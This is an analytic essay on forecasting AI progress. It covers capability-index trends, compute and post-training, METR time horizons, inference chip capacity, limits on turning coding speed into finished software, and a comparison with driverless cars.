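Epoch AI fitted one straight line to ten record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fitted another to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The table extends both lines and compares them with later records. The score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the one for Claude Fable 5.2 from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

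| Record model | Date | ECI | Non-reasoning trend | Reasoning trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 134 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 138 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 144 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 145 | 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 146 | 168 |

On the reasoning trend, the expected score for 3 December 2026 is 169, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175, so Claude Fable 5.2 is near the top of the expected range. It scored 8 points more than GPT-6 Astra, a gain that takes about seven months on the trend, but one model isn't enough to establish a new trend. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in one edition of the index and 162 in another. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI estimates the scores and their uncertainty, so differences of about one point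 mean little.

Up to 2024, the index rose 6 points a year while training compute grew 5-fold a year (0.70 orders of magnitude), or about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster in 2024 who knew that compute would keep growing at that pace, and assumed the same ratio, would have predicted an index about 20 points too low for September 2026. The index instead rose 14 points a year, which at that ratio would have required compute to grow roughly 40-fold a year.

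A forecast actually made in August 2024 could have been less accurate, because the record score on the index had risen only from 126 to 130 in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about 3 points a year. GPT-4 was so far ahead at its launch that it led the index for about a year. After that, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

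Starting a series with such an exceptional model makes the trend that follows look flat. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis, with scores going back to 2021, the best score rose about 8 points a year from Google's GLaM in December 2021 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, though GLaM's score is very uncertain (89 to 116). That analysis estimated the acceleration at 90%. The speed-up therefore still appears with a different starting point, but it looks closer to a doubling, which is smaller than the jump from 6 to 14 points a year.

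### What sped up, and when

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, predicted the following months, and repeated this with later dates. For three measures (the ECI, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon, which is explained below), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the ECI, the initial jump was about 5 points, or nine months of progress at the old rate.

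The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools, a setting that developers have not concentrated on. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check answers automatically. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a general speed-up than agreement among three independent measures would be. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

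The accelerations do not line up exactly with the release of o1-preview. Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024 and the METR horizon's to October. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the METR acceleration to February or March 2024, and points out that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. There are too few record-setting models for a fit to date a break to the month. Reasoning also arrived together with more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, so the data do not show which of the three mattered most.

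### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The 5-fold trend and the index often follow different models, because the trend is based on those that used the most compute and the index on those that scored best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5-fold a year would have multiplied training compute by 56 over that period.

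OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 just over five months apart in 2025, and they scored 138 and 150 on the ECI. At 6 points a year, that 12-point gain would have taken about two years. Yet GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Transformer, an AI news site, explains in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that training compute had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier GPT generation, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. A forecaster who assumed that a model as good as GPT-5 required a run of that size would have predicted its arrival too late.

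The saving came from post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for everything afterwards. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training performs equally well, which reduces the total cost about ninefold. These amounts are illustrative, and GPT-4.5 probably cost about $400 million to train. The saving also differs between benchmarks.

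OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Large models are slow and expensive to run through practice problems, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more good problems to train on.

Extra pre-training still improved performance in GPT-4.5. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow compared eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate the gain to expect from extra pre-training. GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as that comparison predicted. But developers had found a cheaper way to improve performance, and the size of the final training run no longer tracked capability.

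Total compute still grew. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports, that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. OpenAI needed many chips to find a method that reduced the compute needed for the final run, so a forecaster who counts only final runs misses much of the compute used.

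Post-training can provide such a gain for little extra compute only while it is a small part of the total. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and each further tripling would then require roughly twice as much total compute. For this reason Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the developers of closed models have not published their training compute for 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on these models are limited from early 2025 onwards. The rise in the index in 2026 is therefore better documented than the growth in compute behind it.

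### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in human working time instead of index points. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

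The environmental organisation Globaia summarises METR's time-horizon record as a rise from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That is about 15 doublings in seven years, or one every six months. Progress has sped up. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. The post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts growth since 2024 at about 10-fold a year, a doubling every three and a half months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days, which would mean 17-fold growth a year.

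The doubling time matters much more to a forecast than the starting point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, gives an example. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and reaching a month of work would take about eight doublings. At 218 days per doubling, a model would reach that point 4.8 years after o1, in late 2029. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 218 days later, whereas halving the doubling time would make it 2.4 years earlier.

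METR's tasks also limit the horizons it can measure, and it considers values above 16 hours unreliable. Suppose a suite has only six tasks longer than 16 hours. A model that solves three of them has a success rate of 50% at that length, and one lucky success raises it to 67%, which could lengthen the estimated horizon considerably. If the model solves all six, the curve never falls to 50% within the data, so the estimate depends on extrapolation. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay skilled people for days or weeks to time each one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that, more broadly, models are improving faster than the tests built to measure them. A horizon that appears to stop growing near 17 hours would therefore be weak evidence of a slowdown.

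Most employers also need more than half of tasks done correctly. If the risk of failure is the same for every hour of a task, a model with a 17-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a horizon of about five and a half hours at 80% and 15 minutes at 99%. Real tasks do not follow this rule exactly, but it shows how quickly the usable task length shrinks as the required reliability rises.

### What a compute slowdown would do to the horizon

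Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect the horizon to hardware. They begin with the observation that horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. Their model has two parts. The horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* times algorithmic efficiency *A*:

log *Y* = constant + *γ* (log *A* + log *C*)

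Efficiency improves because researchers run experiments, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If *E* is the compute for experiments, the model settles into a state in which

growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

where *λ* measures how much extra experiments help and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, combining the two parts gives

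growth of *Y* = *γ* (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

All the growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. In this model, compute allows both larger training runs and the experiments that produce better methods.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts *λ*/*β* at about 0.95. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.89. If compute grows 4-fold a year, the horizon should grow 3.4-fold a year and double about every seven months, which matches the original METR trend. If compute growth drops to 2-fold a year, the doubling time becomes nearly 14 months.

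Whitfill and colleagues tested the first part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute along roughly straight lines of similar slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after an adjustment for how each model divided compute between size and data. Most of these horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

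The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from 7 to 14 months, a target two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives three and a half years late. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer, and the delay for a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

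Growth in time horizons since 2024 is hard to reconcile with a constant ratio between the two trends. With compute growing 4-fold a year, the old horizon growth of 3.3-fold a year implies a ratio of 0.86, while 10-fold growth implies 1.66. The paper's model can fit this only if the new training methods had a temporary effect, or if efficiency can improve for reasons other than more compute. The recent gains also raise the starting point to 17 hours, which is 3.3 doublings short of a month of work. Even at 14 months per doubling from April 2026, an AI model would reach a month in early 2030, three years before the paper's date. This estimate is rough because the 17-hour measurement is above METR's ceiling.

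### Whether software could make up for slower hardware

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also says that limits on compute would slow the horizon's growth, but it predicts a milder effect because developers would partly compensate by investing more in better methods. It adds that AI systems will probably do a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon.

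The disagreement is about whether researchers or experiments limit progress. In the main version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that efficiency depends on experimental compute alone. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software-only singularity, also called a software intelligence explosion. A version in the appendix adds human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

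The appendix's formula also shows how much research labour the optimistic view requires. It gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in producing new methods and compute one-third. If all compute stayed flat while research labour doubled every year, the horizon would grow only 1.2-fold a year. Labour would have to grow about tenfold a year for the horizon to grow 1.9-fold. Hiring could not achieve that, but AI systems doing research might, if enough copies could run on the same chips. The formula assumes that extra labour can always substitute for experiments, so the horizon would grow more slowly if some experiments are indispensable.

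Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research. Globaia reports that a METR assessment in November 2026 estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR also warned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Anthropic's compute was still growing fast, so the estimate does not show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

Compute would keep growing even if spending slowed. Epoch AI points out that flat spending still adds chips every year, and that newer chips do more per dollar. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, which left two-thirds of it less than a year old. If annual spending then stayed flat and performance per dollar improved 49% a year, the total would double in the next year and grow 1.7-fold in the year after that, ignoring retired chips. In Whitfill's model, this slower growth would make the horizon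 take longer to double, but it would keep doubling.

The leading developers may reach that slower phase later than the rest of the industry, because they can still take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together start with 20% and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's chip supply.

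### How many sessions the installed chips can serve

A capable model has little practical effect if there are too few chips to run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens per second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. It counted 3.4 million of these chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights.

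The method applies the roofline reasoning about arithmetic and memory bandwidth, and assumes that operators use both at once by processing one user's prompt while generating another user's answer. Epoch AI compared the calculated speeds with 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. The calculations matched the measurements best when chips were assumed to reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth. For short requests, this lowered the estimate for a 72-chip GB200 system from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

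Each request in the table produces 1,000 tokens of output. The last column is the total divided by 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed Epoch AI assumed users would accept.

| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Simultaneous sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

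The same chips can serve 40 times as many short conversations as long agent sessions. At the longest setting, they could serve only one session for every two of the world's roughly 30 million software engineers.

Epoch AI based its demand estimate on those engineers, about 47% of whom use AI daily. Reported use at Meta works out to about a million output tokens per employee per day. At Kimi's prices, the $300 a day that some Apple engineers may reportedly spend would buy 25 million tokens. If every engineer who uses AI daily used it at rates between these two, they would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Total token use at Google and across all providers has been growing about 10-fold a year, while supply for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold. Even the 4.6-fold growth in the Inference Performance Index for agent work is much slower than the growth in demand.

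If demand keeps growing 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would overtake supply for requests of 25,000 tokens after about five months on the high estimate and three years on the low one. With 128,000-token requests, demand would overtake supply after ten months on the low estimate, and was already eight times supply on the high one. The date is much less certain than the difference in growth rates, because the estimate leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing power, the engineers' use is partly hypothetical, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small models.

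Prices and rationing suggest that the limit has started to matter. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in 2026, and that Anthropic reduced users' quotas at peak times. Developers can respond by moving routine work to smaller models, which improve quickly, so a shortage would affect the newest and largest models most. Hardware forecasts are directly useful in this case because the difficulty is running enough copies of a model that is already capable.

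### From faster coding to finished software

Benchmark records also do not directly predict how well AI completes real work. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set the overall ECI record in September 2026 but scored 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Tests of whole projects have shown a larger gap between benchmark scores and finished work. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Clients pay for a complete result, and one serious mistake can make the rest of the work useless.

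When people use AI as an assistant, they can correct such mistakes, so practical results depend on the person as well as the model. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) adds that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

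Amdahl's law shows that such a gap can appear even if the AI works well. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest consists of deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, then

speed-up of releases = 1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.3

Even if writing code took no time, this would rise only to 1.56. The 36% was chosen to fit the result, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. Developers may also start more projects that they never finish, or split their work into smaller pieces, which raises measured activity without adding anything to a release.

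He and colleagues (2026) identify code review as the limit on how many changes a team can accept. If a team can review ten changes a week and AI raises submissions from eight to 22, twelve go unreviewed and accepted changes rise by only a quarter. More computing power would lengthen the queue. Better models could shorten it by making fewer mistakes or by reviewing code themselves, but only if the team trusts them enough to let people check less. Forecasts of hardware or benchmark scores do not cover this step between producing code and accepting it.

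### Faster computers and driverless cars

A driving mistake can kill someone before anybody reviews it. In April 2019 Tesla introduced a computer for its cars that processed camera images 21 times as fast as the one it replaced. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million driverless taxis would be on the road in 2020, but Tesla had none that year. It opened a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor the driving.

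A faster computer lets a driverless car run a larger neural network or process more images per second, but neither shows that the car is safe in rare situations. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. Driverless cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. Larger fleets, simulations and counts of less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. But a faster onboard chip does not reduce the number of miles needed, and a major software change makes some of the earlier miles less relevant.

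Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. It limited the problem by operating in a small area it had mapped in detail, and its cars used laser sensors and radar as well as cameras. The difference between the two companies that year therefore reflects sensors, maps and where the cars drove more than growth in onboard computing.

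In Tesla's case, faster computing did not lead to proven reliability. The company had also underestimated the computing power it needed. In January 2025 Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the 2019 computer in the cars of customers who had bought its self-driving package.
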